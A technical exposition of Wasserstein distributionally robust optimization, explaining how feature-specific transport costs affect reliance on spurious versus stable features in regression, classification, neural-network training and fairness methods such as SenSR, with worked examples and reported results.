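β_V = (1 − √(δ/(2 − δ))) / 2 for δ ≤ 1, and β_V = 0 from there on.

The coefficient on V is 0.5 at δ = 0, as in ERM, about 0.21 at δ = 0.5, and zero at δ = 1. Over the same range, the coefficient on S rises from 0.5 to 1, so increasing δ moves weight from V to S instead of shrinking both coefficients.

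The exact zero comes from the square roots in the formula. Ridge regression instead adds kβ_V² to the mean squared error, which in this example gives β_V = 1/(2 + k), a positive value for every finite k.

The transport cost on S must also be infinite for the penalty to remove V while keeping S. With λ_S = 100, λ_V = 1 and δ = 1, the coefficients are about 0.81 on S and 0.14 on V. When λ_S is finite and β_S is not zero, the penalty √(β_S²/λ_S + β_V²/λ_V) has zero slope in β_V at β_V = 0, so a small coefficient on V adds almost nothing to it. In this example, V's coefficient stays nonzero until δ = 52, where both coefficients reach zero together.

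With several suspect features, the Euclidean norm ‖β_V‖ sets all their coefficients to zero at the same radius. To drop them one at a time, a practitioner can base the transport cost on the largest change in any suspect feature, as in the square-root Lasso. All the coefficients are then zero only if every |E[rVⱼ]| is at most √δ · √E[r²].

### Why equal prices can increase reliance on V

An isotropic cost shrinks the coefficients, but it can shrink the one on S faster. To see why, let Σ be the covariance matrix of the features and b the vector of their covariances with Y. Setting the gradient of √M + √δ · ‖β‖_{Λ⁻¹} to zero gives

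(Σ + kΛ⁻¹)β = b, where k = √(δM)/‖β‖_{Λ⁻¹}.

This is the equation of a ridge regression with strength k and feature weights 1/λⱼ. In the running example Σ has variances 1 and 3 and covariance 1, while b = (1, 2). The solution satisfies

β_V/β_S = (1 + 2k/λ_S) / (1 + k/λ_V).

When the transport costs for S and V are both 1, the ratio is (1 + 2k)/(1 + k). It starts at 1, the ERM value, and approaches 2 as δ approaches 2.5, where both coefficients reach zero. The ratio falls instead only if the transport cost for S is more than twice that for V.

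When the transport cost weights both features equally, V has an advantage because its covariance with Y is twice that of S. As the penalty grows, the coefficients become proportional to these covariances, and the correlation between the two features matters less. The advantage depends partly on units. If the practitioner divides V by its standard deviation, √3, before applying equal weights, a unit change in the original V adds only a third as much to the transport cost as a unit change in S. The ratio of V's coefficient to S's, in the original units, then falls from 1 towards 2/3 as the penalty grows.

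Using two features also makes the adversary's moves less effective. The predictor S has a training error of 1 and a coefficient norm of 1, so its worst-case error under an isotropic transport cost is (1 + √δ)². The ERM predictor 0.5S + 0.5V has a training error of 0.5 and a norm of √0.5, so its worst-case error is half as large at every radius. If moving S has infinite cost, the worst-case errors are 1 for S alone and (√0.5 + 0.5√δ)² for ERM, and S alone is better once δ exceeds about 0.34.

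The table compares the predictors at δ = 13/29, or about 0.45, where the isotropic coefficients are simple fractions, 2/7 and 3/7.

| Predictor | β_S | β_V | Error in training (α = 1) | Error after reversal (α = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| Equal prices | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 3.53 |
| Infinite price on S | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 1.78 |
| S alone | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

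A transport cost that weights all features equally gives a worse predictor than ERM both in training and after the reversal. Changing the radius would not help much. After the reversal, this isotropic predictor has a larger error than ERM at every positive radius up to about 0.52, and its error never falls below 2, the error of predicting zero. The restricted cost reduces training accuracy somewhat but halves the error after the reversal.

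Equal transport costs can even make the model rely on V when ERM does not. Keep Y = S + ε, but let V = S + η, a noisy copy of S that adds no information about Y once S is known. ERM gives coefficients of 1 on S and 0 on V. With equal transport costs and δ = 1/6, the coefficients are 0.4 on S and 0.2 on V. If moving S has infinite cost, E[rV] is zero and so is the coefficient on V at every radius.

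Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found the same effect in adversarial training, where each example has a fixed perturbation budget. They study linear regression on Gaussian features. The core features determine the target up to noise, and the spurious features add no information once the core features are known, so ERM would ignore them. In their calculations with two core and three spurious features, a larger Euclidean-norm budget increased the spurious features' share of the squared coefficients. They explain that when a model relies only on core features, the adversary can use its whole budget to perturb them, so the learner does better by relying on spurious features too.

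When the budget limits the largest change in any feature, spreading weight across features has no such benefit, because the adversary can change every feature by the full amount. Moayeri and colleagues found increased reliance on spurious features under this norm only when those features had a larger scale than the core ones. They also tested twenty adversarially trained image classifiers on five benchmarks, including Waterbirds, and found that they relied on backgrounds more than their normally trained counterparts did. These tests used neural networks and fixed budgets, so they support the linear analysis of Wasserstein balls only indirectly.

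Uniform shrinkage does help against some spurious features. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) analyses linear regression with a spurious pattern that occurs in few training examples, and finds that a squared penalty on the coefficients can reduce the model's use of it. A rare pattern has a small variance and a small covariance with the target, so ridge shrinkage affects it strongly. The water behind 95% of waterbirds is neither rare nor small, so this reasoning doesn't apply to it.

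### Classification and the unsquared distance

Logistic regression has a similar formula, but with a different transport cost. Let the labels be +1 and −1, with loss log(1 + exp(−yβᵀx)), and charge for the distance √((x − x')ᵀΛ(x − x')) without squaring it. If label changes have an infinite price, the worst-case loss is

(1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢβᵀxᵢ)) + δ · ‖β‖_{Λ⁻¹}.

Blanchet and colleagues state this result for the squared cost, but their proof uses the unsquared distance, which the formula requires. The loss changes by at most 1 for each unit change in βᵀx, and moving x a distance d changes βᵀx by at most d · ‖β‖_{Λ⁻¹}. An average distance of δ can therefore raise the average loss by at most δ · ‖β‖_{Λ⁻¹}. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues take a small fraction of one training example and move it very far in the most damaging direction. As the fraction shrinks and the distance grows,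 the increase in average loss approaches this bound.

The unsquared distance would not work for squared-error regression. Doubling the length of a long move would roughly quadruple the loss but only double the transport cost. The worst-case loss would therefore be infinite at every positive radius, so Stefansson and colleagues exclude such costs.

In the worst-case distribution for regression with a squared cost, every example with a nonzero residual moves, while for logistic regression a tiny share of the data can move arbitrarily far. Real features often have limits, as pixel intensities do, that rule out such extreme moves. The worst case over distributions within those limits is then at most the value of the formula, so the penalty may be larger than necessary.

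The price of each feature affects its coefficient in the same way as before. With an infinite price on S, the penalty becomes δ · ‖β_V‖ when V has unit price. The coefficient on V is zero when

δ ≥ ‖E[(T − p)V]‖,

where T is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one, and p is the probability that the best S-only logistic model assigns to a positive label. The difference T − p takes the place of the regression residual. There is no square root on δ, because the cost is no longer squared.

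### A finite price on label changes

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues also assign label changes a finite transport cost κ, because recorded labels often contain errors. In classification, the adversary can then flip a label instead of moving the features. Each example contributes the larger of its loss with the recorded label and its loss with the opposite label minus κγ, where γ is, as before, the penalty per unit of transport cost.

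For the logistic loss, flipping an example's label raises its loss by yβᵀx, which is large when the model is confidently correct. The adversary gains from the flip only if this increase exceeds κγ. Since γ must be at least ‖β‖_{Λ⁻¹}, the adversary never gains by flipping the label of an example within a distance κ of the decision boundary. The possibility of label flips therefore discourages high confidence on examples far from the boundary, whichever features produce it.

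In regression a finite label price changes the penalty directly. For loss functions whose slope never exceeds 1, such as the absolute error, and a cost of ‖x − x'‖ + κ|y − y'|, the general formula of Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues gives a penalty of

δ · max(‖β‖_*, 1/κ),

where ‖·‖_* is the dual norm. Coefficients with a norm below 1/κ add nothing to the penalty, because the adversary does more damage by moving the labels. If S has an infinite price and V a unit price, the model can thus use V with a coefficient of up to 1/κ for free.

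*Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets* (2025) uses a Mahalanobis distance on the features and the label together, again with the absolute error. When the matrix is diagonal and κ is the label's entry, the penalty is the radius times √(Σⱼ βⱼ²/λⱼ + 1/κ). The derivation for squared error and a squared cost goes through in the same way if the label is treated as one more coordinate, and gives the worst-case error

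(√M + √δ · √(Σⱼ βⱼ²/λⱼ + 1/κ))².

The extra term makes the penalty flat around β_V = 0 for any finite κ, so the learner keeps some weight on V whenever E[rV] is not zero. In the running example with an infinite cost on S, a unit cost on V and δ = 1, an infinite label cost gives β_V = 0. A label cost of 100 gives about 0.14, and a label cost of 1 gives about 0.37, which is not far below the ERM coefficient of 0.5.

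## Training neural networks against weighted perturbations

Strong duality holds for neural networks as well as for linear models, but the closed form for linear models does not apply to networks. A network's loss can rise and fall many times as the features x' move away from those of a training example, so finding the x' that maximises the loss minus γ times the transport cost requires a numerical search.

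### Fixing the multiplier

Sinha and colleagues make the problem easier by choosing γ in advance instead of the radius δ. The learner then minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ sup_{x'} [ℓ(θ; x', yᵢ) − γ c(xᵢ, x')].

Each training step has three parts:

1. Draw an example (x, y).
2. Start at x' = x and take several steps of gradient ascent on the loss minus γ times the cost (15 steps in their experiments).
3. Update θ with the gradient of the loss at (x', y), treating x' as fixed.

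Treating x' as fixed is valid if the search has found the maximum, because a small change in x' then has no first-order effect on the objective. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as with ERM.

The radius now results from training. If the search finds the true maxima, the moved examples are a worst case for the ball whose radius equals their average transport cost. To reach a particular radius, a practitioner has to adjust γ and train again.

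A fixed multiplier cannot reproduce every fixed radius. In the running example, with an infinite price on S and a unit price on V, the learner minimises ((1 − β_V)² + β_V²) / (1 − β_V²/γ), which gives

β_V = (1 + 2γ − √(1 + 4γ²)) / 2.

The coefficient on V is positive for every γ above zero. A fixed radius of 1 removes V from the model, whereas γ = 0.1 leaves V with a coefficient of 0.09 and implies a radius of 0.80. Lowering γ further brings the implied radius closer to 1, but it never reaches 1.

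### How prices enter the search

With the Mahalanobis cost, plain gradient ascent with step size η is

x' ← x' + η [∇ₓℓ(θ; x', y) − 2γΛ(x' − x)].

The second term pulls x' back towards x, most strongly in the features with large weights λⱼ. This term is zero at the first step, where x' equals x, so an attack that takes a single plain gradient step ignores Λ. Large weights also require small steps. If ηγλⱼ exceeds 1 and the loss is nearly flat in feature j, the pull overshoots x by more each time and the search diverges.

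Running the ascent on the rescaled features Λ^{1/2}x avoids both problems. In the original units, the step becomes

x' ← x' + η [Λ⁻¹∇ₓℓ(θ; x', y) − 2γ(x' − x)].

If the transport cost weights S 100 times as heavily as V, the same gradient moves S one hundredth as far as V. An infinite weight makes the corresponding entry of Λ⁻¹ zero, so the feature never moves.

### When the search finds the worst case

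Gradient ascent with suitable steps finds the global maximum if the loss minus the cost is strongly concave in x'. For a Mahalanobis cost, this means that 2γΛ must exceed the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, ∇ₓ²ℓ, by a fixed margin in every direction and at every x'. With the squared distance as the cost, γ > L/2 is enough, where L is the maximum rate at which the input gradient changes. (Sinha and colleagues state the condition as γ ≥ L because they scale the cost differently.)

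If S has infinite weight, only the curvature in V matters, and 2γλ_V must exceed it. Halving the weight on V therefore doubles the γ required. For linear regression, the condition reduces to γ > βᵀΛ⁻¹β, and the optimal γ for a given radius always satisfies it. For a network, the γ that corresponds to a useful radius may be much too small to satisfy the condition.

Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst case is NP-hard for networks with the common ReLU activation, whose slope jumps at zero, so they recommend smooth activations. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their objective was strongly concave at 98% of the training images. Their model was at least 99% accurate on the test set and withstood small attacks better than a model trained with ERM. Against large attacks, where the guarantee no longer applies, it did worse than models trained with other forms of adversarial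 training.

This is a serious limitation for spurious features, since replacing a background is a large change. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, argue that the condition is rarely useful for networks. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, published upper bounds on how fast the output can change with the input reach the order of 10⁶, and curvature is generally at least as hard to bound. A γ large enough to guarantee concavity keeps the moved examples so close to the originals that training is nearly the same as ERM.

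### Better searches without concavity

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues (September 2026) start from a property of the exact worst case. If two examples have the same label, swapping their destinations leaves the total loss unchanged, so an optimal adversary never chooses destinations that could be swapped to reduce the transport cost. They call this property cyclical monotonicity. Searching for each example's destination separately can violate it. In one case from the paper, gradient ascent moves (−1, 1) to (2.17, 1.98) and (1, −1) to (−3.96, −2.00), at a total squared distance of 36.6. Swapping the destinations reduces this to 28.0.

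The paper proposes two remedies. Multi-start particle ascent (MPA) alternates gradient ascent with a reassignment step that gives each example the best destination found by any example in the batch. The second method trains another network to produce the moves as the gradient of a convex function, which guarantees that they are cyclically monotone. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. AutoAttack is a standard suite of attacks, and CIFAR-10.1 and 10.2 are newer test sets for the same classes. Sinkhorn DRO and WFR, a method from 2025, smooth the adversary's problem and sample from its solution.

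| Method | Accuracy (%) | Under AutoAttack | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | Corrupted images | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.12 | 0.20 | 87.12 | 83.14 | 81.92 | not given |
| Separate ascent | 90.08 | 48.86 | 80.27 | 76.16 | 79.20 | 1,320 |
| Sinkhorn DRO | 90.00 | 49.61 | 80.20 | 76.48 | 79.41 | 6,241 |
| WFR | 91.03 | 50.37 | 81.24 | 77.09 | 81.10 | 6,396 |
| MPA | 91.39 | 54.47 | 82.23 | 78.45 | 83.23 | 3,612 |
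| Convex network | 91.41 | 57.71 | 82.56 | 80.12 | 82.77 | 4,037 |

The new methods do better than the other robust methods in every accuracy column, but ERM is still the most accurate on the two newer test sets. The paper also says the convex network trains faster than every other DRO baseline, but separate ascent took a third of the time. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, the convex-network method kept the pole up longest in every variant, including those with poles heavier or shorter than any in training.

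All these experiments used an isotropic cost, and none included a planted spurious feature. Solving the isotropic problem more exactly may not reduce reliance on spurious features, since in the running example the exact isotropic solution did worse than ERM after the reversal. For a finite Λ, both methods can run on the rescaled features. If changing S has an infinite transport cost, MPA would need a different reassignment step, because an example could take only the V part of another example's destination. For photographs, this would mean pasting in another picture's background.

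### A gradient penalty for small radii

When the radius is small, the search can be replaced by a penalty. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features of example i. A small move Δ raises the loss by about gᵢᵀΔ, so the adversary maximises

gᵢᵀΔ − γΔᵀΛΔ.

The best move is Δ = Λ⁻¹gᵢ/(2γ), and the maximum is gᵢᵀΛ⁻¹gᵢ/(4γ). Let G² be the average of gᵢᵀΛ⁻¹gᵢ over the examples. The dual then adds γδ + G²/(4γ) to the training loss, which is smallest at γ = G/(2√δ). The worst-case loss is therefore approximately

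(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; zᵢ) + √δ · √((1/N) Σᵢ ‖∇ₓℓ(θ; zᵢ)‖²_{Λ⁻¹}).

For linear regression this gives M + 2√(δM)·‖β‖_{Λ⁻¹}, where M is the mean squared training error. The exact answer also includes δ‖β‖²_{Λ⁻¹}, which is negligible for small δ.

With γ fixed, the penalty is G²/(4γ), which is proportional to the average squared gradient, with no square root. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, derive this version for half the squared distance, which changes the factor to 1/(2γ). Their proof gives this factor, but their main text has 1/γ. They also show that the approximation is accurate when γ is much larger than L, so it has the same limits as the concavity guarantee.

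If S has an infinite price, the penalty contains only the gradients with respect to V:

√δ · √((1/N) Σᵢ ‖∇_Vℓ(θ; zᵢ)‖²/λ_V).

This penalty can be close to zero while the model still relies on V. In logistic regression the gradient is −(T − p)β_V, where T is 1 for a positive label and 0 otherwise, and p is the predicted probability of a positive label. If the model classifies every training example correctly and confidently, T − p is close to zero whatever β_V is. A large change in V could still reverse the predictions, but the approximation is accurate only for small changes.

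### Penalties on annotated regions

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, arrived at a similar penalty without using transport. An annotator marks the irrelevant features of each example with a mask, Aₙd = 1, and training adds

λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙd · ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)²,

where ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k and λ₁ sets the strength of the penalty. This resembles the fixed-multiplier penalty for a cost that is infinite outside the mask. The mask can differ between examples, and a transport cost can do the same by depending on the example that the adversary is moving.

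However, the two penalties use different gradients. For a linear two-class model that predicts one class with probability p, the gradient in Ross and colleagues' formula is (1 − 2p)β_V. Its magnitude is largest for confident predictions and zero at p = ½, so the penalty still applies when the model fits the training data perfectly.

The main test, Decoy MNIST, adds a grey square to a random corner of each digit image. The square's shade reveals the digit in training but is random in testing. A small network scored 99.6% in training but 55% in testing. With masks over the squares, it matched the 96% it reached on ordinary MNIST. Another test added four measurements of iris flowers to a set of breast cancer data. Removing them at test time cut accuracy from 92% to 81% for a model trained without the penalty, but made almost no difference to one trained with it.

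Ross and colleagues could have deleted the four columns in the second test, but they prefer a soft penalty because annotators can mark the wrong features. Annotation is also expensive, but in an artificial task with two equally valid rules, 50 annotated images (0.2% of the data) were enough to change which rule the network learned, as long as every training batch included some of them.

When no annotations are available, Ross and colleagues train one model, mark the inputs where its gradients are largest, and train a second model with a penalty on those inputs. One round of this restored the accuracy on Decoy MNIST. But the procedure would also discard a stable feature if the first model relied on it, so a domain expert has to choose between the models.

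In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) show that gradient penalties act only locally. They trained a network on two features, one of them irrelevant, and penalised its gradient with respect to the irrelevant one. That gradient was close to zero at every training point, but the decision boundary curved between the points. Only a strong additional penalty on the network's weights straightened it.

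Heo and colleagues propose training on the worst perturbation inside each mask, with the same limit for every example, as in an ∞-Wasserstein ball. In the two-feature test, a method that bounds the effect of all such perturbations gave a nearly straight boundary without the extra weight penalty. The method scales poorly, and they recommend it only for networks with fewer than four layers. For larger networks, they search for the worst perturbation by gradient ascent, which may not find it.

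Random noise also works less well when the mask covers many features, because the noise partly averages out across them. Suppose that D irrelevant features each equal the target exactly, and that one relevant feature equals the target plus noise of variance 1/K. Heo and colleagues show that training with random noise on the irrelevant features gives the relevant one a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 10, this weight is 0.5 for 10 irrelevant features and 0.01 for 990. Training against the exact worst case, with a limit on the largest change in any feature, would avoid this problem, but gradient ascent may not find that worst case. Heo and colleagues got the best results in their experiments by combining perturbations with the gradient penalty, and they report error rates 20–90% below those of the best earlier method.

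### What pixel prices cannot express

A Mahalanobis cost on pixels depends only on the difference between two images. The same difference can change the background of one photograph and the bird in another, so no choice of Λ assigns a low cost to all background changes and a high cost to all bird changes. Using a separate mask for each image solves this problem, but it doesn't help with texture, which also covers the object.

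For example, suppose a 224 × 224 image consists of alternating black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Shifting the stripes by one pixel hardly changes how the image looks, but it turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, which is a squared distance of 50,176. Replacing a bird that fills a 100 × 100 square changes the image by a squared distance of at most 10,000. A small isotropic budget can therefore allow the adversary to replace the bird but not to shift the stripes.

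### Costs in a learned representation

Blanchet and colleagues allow the practitioner to transform the features first and measure the cost afterwards:

c_x(x, x') = (Φ(x) − Φ(x'))ᵀ Λ (Φ(x) − Φ(x')).

The map Φ is assumed to be continuous and to give different inputs different values, because otherwise the adversary could move between some inputs at zero transport cost. A classifier's hidden layers usually violate the second assumption because they discard information. The violation is harmless if the model's prediction depends on x only through Φ(x), because the zero-cost moves then leave the loss unchanged.

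If Φ stays fixed and the predictor is linear in Φ(x), the earlier closed forms apply with Φ(x) in place of x. They give an upper bound on the worst case, because some points in the representation space may not correspond to any real image.

Volpi and colleagues use the output of a network's last hidden layer as Φ and weight its features equally. They repeatedly search for worst-case images, add them to the training set and continue training. They trained on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested on four other digit collections. With γ = 1 and four rounds, accuracy rose from 28.3% to 33.5% on house numbers (SVHN), from 54.8% to 58.4% on MNIST-M and from 40.6% to 44.1% on synthetic digits, but fell from 78.9% to 76.8% on USPS, which closely resembles MNIST. In a separate comparison, a transport cost defined on the representation worked better on unfamiliar collections than one defined on pixels.

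Results on simulated street scenes were also mixed. When the training scenes showed a highway at night, the method improved the labelling of objects in all ten test conditions, but when they showed a city in spring, it made labelling worse in nine of ten. Two follow-up papers, *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization* (2020) and *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source* (2021), loosen the constraint with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. According to the later paper, the original constraint severely limits how far the new images can differ from the old.

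A cost that changes with the network also makes the radius hard to interpret. Multiplying the last hidden layer by 10 and dividing the final weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the cost of every move 100 times as large. Volpi and colleagues do not directly reward this rescaling, because they ignore the cost when updating the weights. Even so, the same γ can correspond to very different shifts in two networks.

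The representation can also merge stable and spurious features. Suppose a network trained by ERM on the running example keeps a single number, h = (S + V)/2. Any weight on h in the transport cost applies to S and V together. After α is reversed, the predictor bh has an error of 2 + b + 0.5b², so no positive b does better than predicting zero, which has an error of 2. The predictor S has an error of 1, but S cannot be recovered from h.

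If the network instead keeps two numbers, S + V and S − V, both S and V can be recovered. A change in V moves the two numbers equally in opposite directions, while a change in S moves them equally in the same direction. A matrix Λ with off-diagonal entries can therefore penalize changes in the two directions separately, as in the earlier lighting example. But the practitioner has to know which direction in the representation corresponds to V, and this cannot be learned from the biased training data alone.

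## Costs set from known sensitive directions or an earlier predictor

Outside knowledge can supply a direction for the transport cost before training starts. A practitioner may know that some changes to an example, such as a different name on a job application, should not affect its prediction, and can assign those changes a low transport cost. Or they may have a predictor from an earlier dataset, and can assign a high cost to changes that alter that predictor's score.

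### Free movement along sensitive directions

Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, designed a transport cost for individual fairness, the requirement that a model treat comparable people alike. Auditors sometimes test for discrimination by changing the names on a stack of CVs and checking whether the applicants then do worse. Sensitive Subspace Robustness (SenSR) lets the adversary make such changes for free. If P is the matrix that projects onto the span of the sensitive directions, the cost is

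(x − x')ᵀ(I − P)(x − x') + ∞ · 1{y ≠ y'}.

A move within the span has zero transport cost, and a move perpendicular to it has a cost equal to its squared length. If V is the sensitive direction in the running example, then λ_V = 0 and λ_S = 1. SenSR trains with the gradient search described earlier, but adjusts the multiplier γ during training to match a chosen radius.

The directions can come from an expert or from data. If the sensitive attribute is known for some people, Yurochkin and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts it from the features and use the coefficient vectors as the directions, after which they no longer need the attribute. If it is not known for anyone, they take a group of examples that the model should treat alike, subtract the group's mean from each, and find the directions in which the group varies most.

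The regression method can pick the wrong direction. Suppose an attribute K is either 1 or −1, n is independent noise, and the features are x₁ = K + n and x₂ = n. The difference x₁ − x₂ equals K, so the regression coefficients point roughly along (1, −1). But a change in K moves the features along (1, 0). If only (1, −1) is free, a model can still use x₁ + x₂ = K + 2n, which depends on K. If (1, 0) is free instead, the model has to rely on x₂, which is independent of K. A causal model of how K affects the features would give the right direction, and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (2025) builds fair costs from such models.

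### Tests on names and incomes

The first experiment used a small neural network that classifies words as positive ("smart") or negative ("anxiety") from their GloVe embeddings, which represent each word by 300 numbers. A person's name should have no sentiment, so Yurochkin and colleagues scored 94 names and compared the average scores of names typical of white and African-American people, and of women and men. To see whether differences in sentiment scores extended beyond names, they also compared a sentence about getting Italian food with the same sentence about Mexican food.

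SenSR's sensitive directions were the 50 main directions of variation among about 11,000 names given to babies in New York. These names included 32 of the 94 test names. A second version used the embeddings of the test names instead. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95 | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Gender debiasing of embeddings | 94 | 6.85 | 4.33 | 3.44 |
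| Isotropic cost | 94 | 3.88 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Projecting out the directions | 94 | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| SenSR, baby names | 94 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| SenSR, test names | 93 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

SenSR nearly removed the gaps but lowered accuracy by one or two points. The version based on the test names did best on those names but much worse on the cuisine sentences, which Yurochkin and colleagues describe as overfitting. Its small gaps on names are also weak evidence, because projecting out the 94 embeddings would turn every test name into the zero vector and make both gaps zero.

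The second experiment used census records of 45,222 people to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year. The sensitive directions were the gender column, the race column and the coefficients of a regression that predicted gender from the other features. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two income classes, was 82.9% for ERM, 82.7% after projection and 78.9% for SenSR.

To test consistency, Yurochkin and colleagues made two copies of each person's record, one listed as a husband and the other as a wife. SenSR gave both copies the same prediction in 93.4% of cases, compared with 84.8% for ERM and 86.8% after projection. When the copies differed in the gender and race columns instead, the figures were 98.4% for SenSR, 86.5% for ERM and 100% after projection. SenSR also reduced the gender gap in true positive rates from 0.179 to 0.068, while projection reduced it to 0.145.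 Adversarial debiasing reached a gap of 0.082 with a balanced accuracy of 81.5%, but its consistency on the spouse test was 80.7%.

In both experiments the test examples came from the same source as the training examples, so the results show that SenSR makes predictions less sensitive to the chosen directions, but not that this improves accuracy after a shift. Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adaptation meets Individual Fairness. And they get along*, give conditions under which reduced sensitivity should improve it. They penalise differences between a model's predictions for comparable examples, including unlabelled examples from the new population. Their bound on the error in the new population is small if some model fits the training population well while giving similar predictions for comparable examples, and if the true regression function also takes similar values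 on them. They also report accuracy gains on new populations in two text datasets.

The theorem assumes that the expectation of Y given all the features is the same in both populations. So it covers a V that is only a noisy copy of S, but not the V of the running example, which adds information about the target in training.

### Why not delete the feature?

Deleting a feature already known to be spurious seems simpler than assigning it a transport cost, and when that cost is zero, this objection is largely correct. The adversary can set V to a constant, so by the earlier argument, no network can have a lower worst-case loss than the best network that ignores the sensitive part. An exact solution of SenSR's minimax problem is therefore no better than projecting out the sensitive directions first and then training with an isotropic cost.

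Yurochkin and colleagues compared SenSR with projection alone and, in the sentiment experiment, with isotropic training alone. They did not compare it with the two combined, so SenSR's advantage over projection may come from its robustness in the remaining directions. The spouse test is consistent with this, because the husband and wife columns were not among the sensitive directions. However, the regression for gender probably gave those columns some weight.

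With a positive transport cost on V, robust training can keep some weight on V instead of deleting it. In the running example, with an infinite cost on S and a unit cost on V, V keeps some weight at radii below 1, and deletion is the solution at radii of 1 or more. The table shows the mean squared error of each predictor if the link between Y and V weakens, vanishes or reverses.

| Predictor | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0 | α = −1 |
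|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.50 | 3.50 |
| Radius 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 1.09 | 1.69 |
| V deleted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ball of radius 0.5 contains every α from 0.5 to 1.5, and the robust predictor's error is at most 0.93 anywhere in it. The robust predictor does better than deletion until α falls to about 0.18, whereas ERM does so only until α falls to about 0.38, the break-even point found earlier. The robust predictor also loses less than deletion if the practitioner was wrong about V and α never changes. But if the link could vanish or reverse, deletion is the better choice.

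Deleting a spurious direction is also harder when it is not a single column. No single coordinate of a word embedding records the ethnicity associated with a name, and in the earlier lighting example the suspect direction was the sum of two pixels. Projection can remove such directions, but only if the practitioner has identified them correctly. In the two-feature example with K, projecting out (1, −1) leaves x₁ + x₂, which still contains some information about K.

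### How much a wrong cost matters

Yurochkin and colleagues also bound the effect of using a cost c that differs from the ideal cost c*. They compare the worst-case loss over the ball around the n training examples, under c, with the worst-case loss over the ball around the true distribution, under c*. With probability at least 1 − t, the two differ for every model in the class by at most

48C/√n + 48LD²/√(nε) + M√(log(2/t)/(2n)) + L·δ_c·D²/√ε.

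In this formula, ε is the radius, not the noise in the running example. C measures the complexity of the model class, and M is the largest possible loss. L is the most the loss can change per unit of distance, where distance is the square root of the transport cost. D is the largest distance between any two examples, and δ_c·D² is the largest error in the cost of any single move. The first three terms reflect sampling error and shrink as n grows. The last term comes from error in the cost and shrinks only if the cost improves.

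The last term follows from a bound on the optimal dual multiplier γ, which is at most L/√ε. If the transport cost of a move is wrong by at most δ_c·D², then the loss minus γ times the cost is wrong by at most γ·δ_c·D², which is at most L·δ_c·D²/√ε. The proof uses the same L for both costs, so L must bound the slope of the loss under each of them.

This bound is loose. Under either cost, an adversary with radius ε can raise the average loss by at most L√ε, so the two worst cases around the same distribution cannot differ by more than that. The wrong-cost term improves on L√ε only if δ_c·D² is smaller than ε. For example, with L = D = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ_c = 0.05, the wrong-cost term is 0.5, while L√ε is 0.1. In the income experiment the radius was 0.001, so the term would be informative only if the cost of every move was accurate to within 0.001.

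The bound also excludes some of the costs that matter most for spurious features. If movement along a direction has zero cost, L is finite only if every model in the class already has constant loss along that direction, which is the insensitivity SenSR is supposed to produce. A small positive cost avoids this, but reducing the cost on V from 1 to 0.01 can make L ten times larger. And if c assigns infinite cost to a feature change that has finite cost under c*, the error in c is infinite.

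Even where the bound applies, it covers only the worst case over the ideal ball, so it gives no protection against shifts outside that ball. It also does not help find c*. Because the bound concerns average losses, a model can satisfy it and still treat a few people very differently from others like them. *Black Loans Matter* (2020) points out that this averaging makes finite-sample guarantees possible.

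### Fixing the score of an earlier predictor

A hospital with few patients may have access to a linear risk score θᵀx that someone fitted to a much larger population. *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* builds such a score into the transport cost by forbidding any move that changes it:

‖x − x'‖² + ∞ · |θᵀ(x − x')| + ∞ · 1{y ≠ y'}.

For linear regression, the worst-case error over the ball is then

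(√M + √δ · min_κ ‖β − κθ‖)²,

where M is the mean squared training error and κ can be any number. The reason is that every permitted move Δ satisfies θᵀΔ = 0, so the change in the prediction, βᵀΔ, equals (β − κθ)ᵀΔ for every κ. It is therefore at most ‖β − κθ‖ · ‖Δ‖, and the best κ gives a limit that the adversary can reach. With the Euclidean norm, the penalty is √δ times the length of the part of β that is perpendicular to θ.

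If θ = (1, 0, 0), the earlier predictor uses only the first feature. Setting κ = β₁ removes the first coefficient from the penalty, which leaves √δ · √(β₂² + β₃²). A transport cost with infinite weight on the first feature and unit weight on the other two gives the same penalty. If the cost instead depends on the largest change in any feature, the penalty is √δ · (|β₂| + |β₃|).

Since κ is free, the new model can rescale the earlier predictor or reverse its sign. As the radius grows, β approaches a multiple of θ, and the new data determine only that multiple. With several earlier predictors, the penalty is the distance from β to their span. If they span the whole feature space, the adversary cannot shift any features and the solution is ERM.

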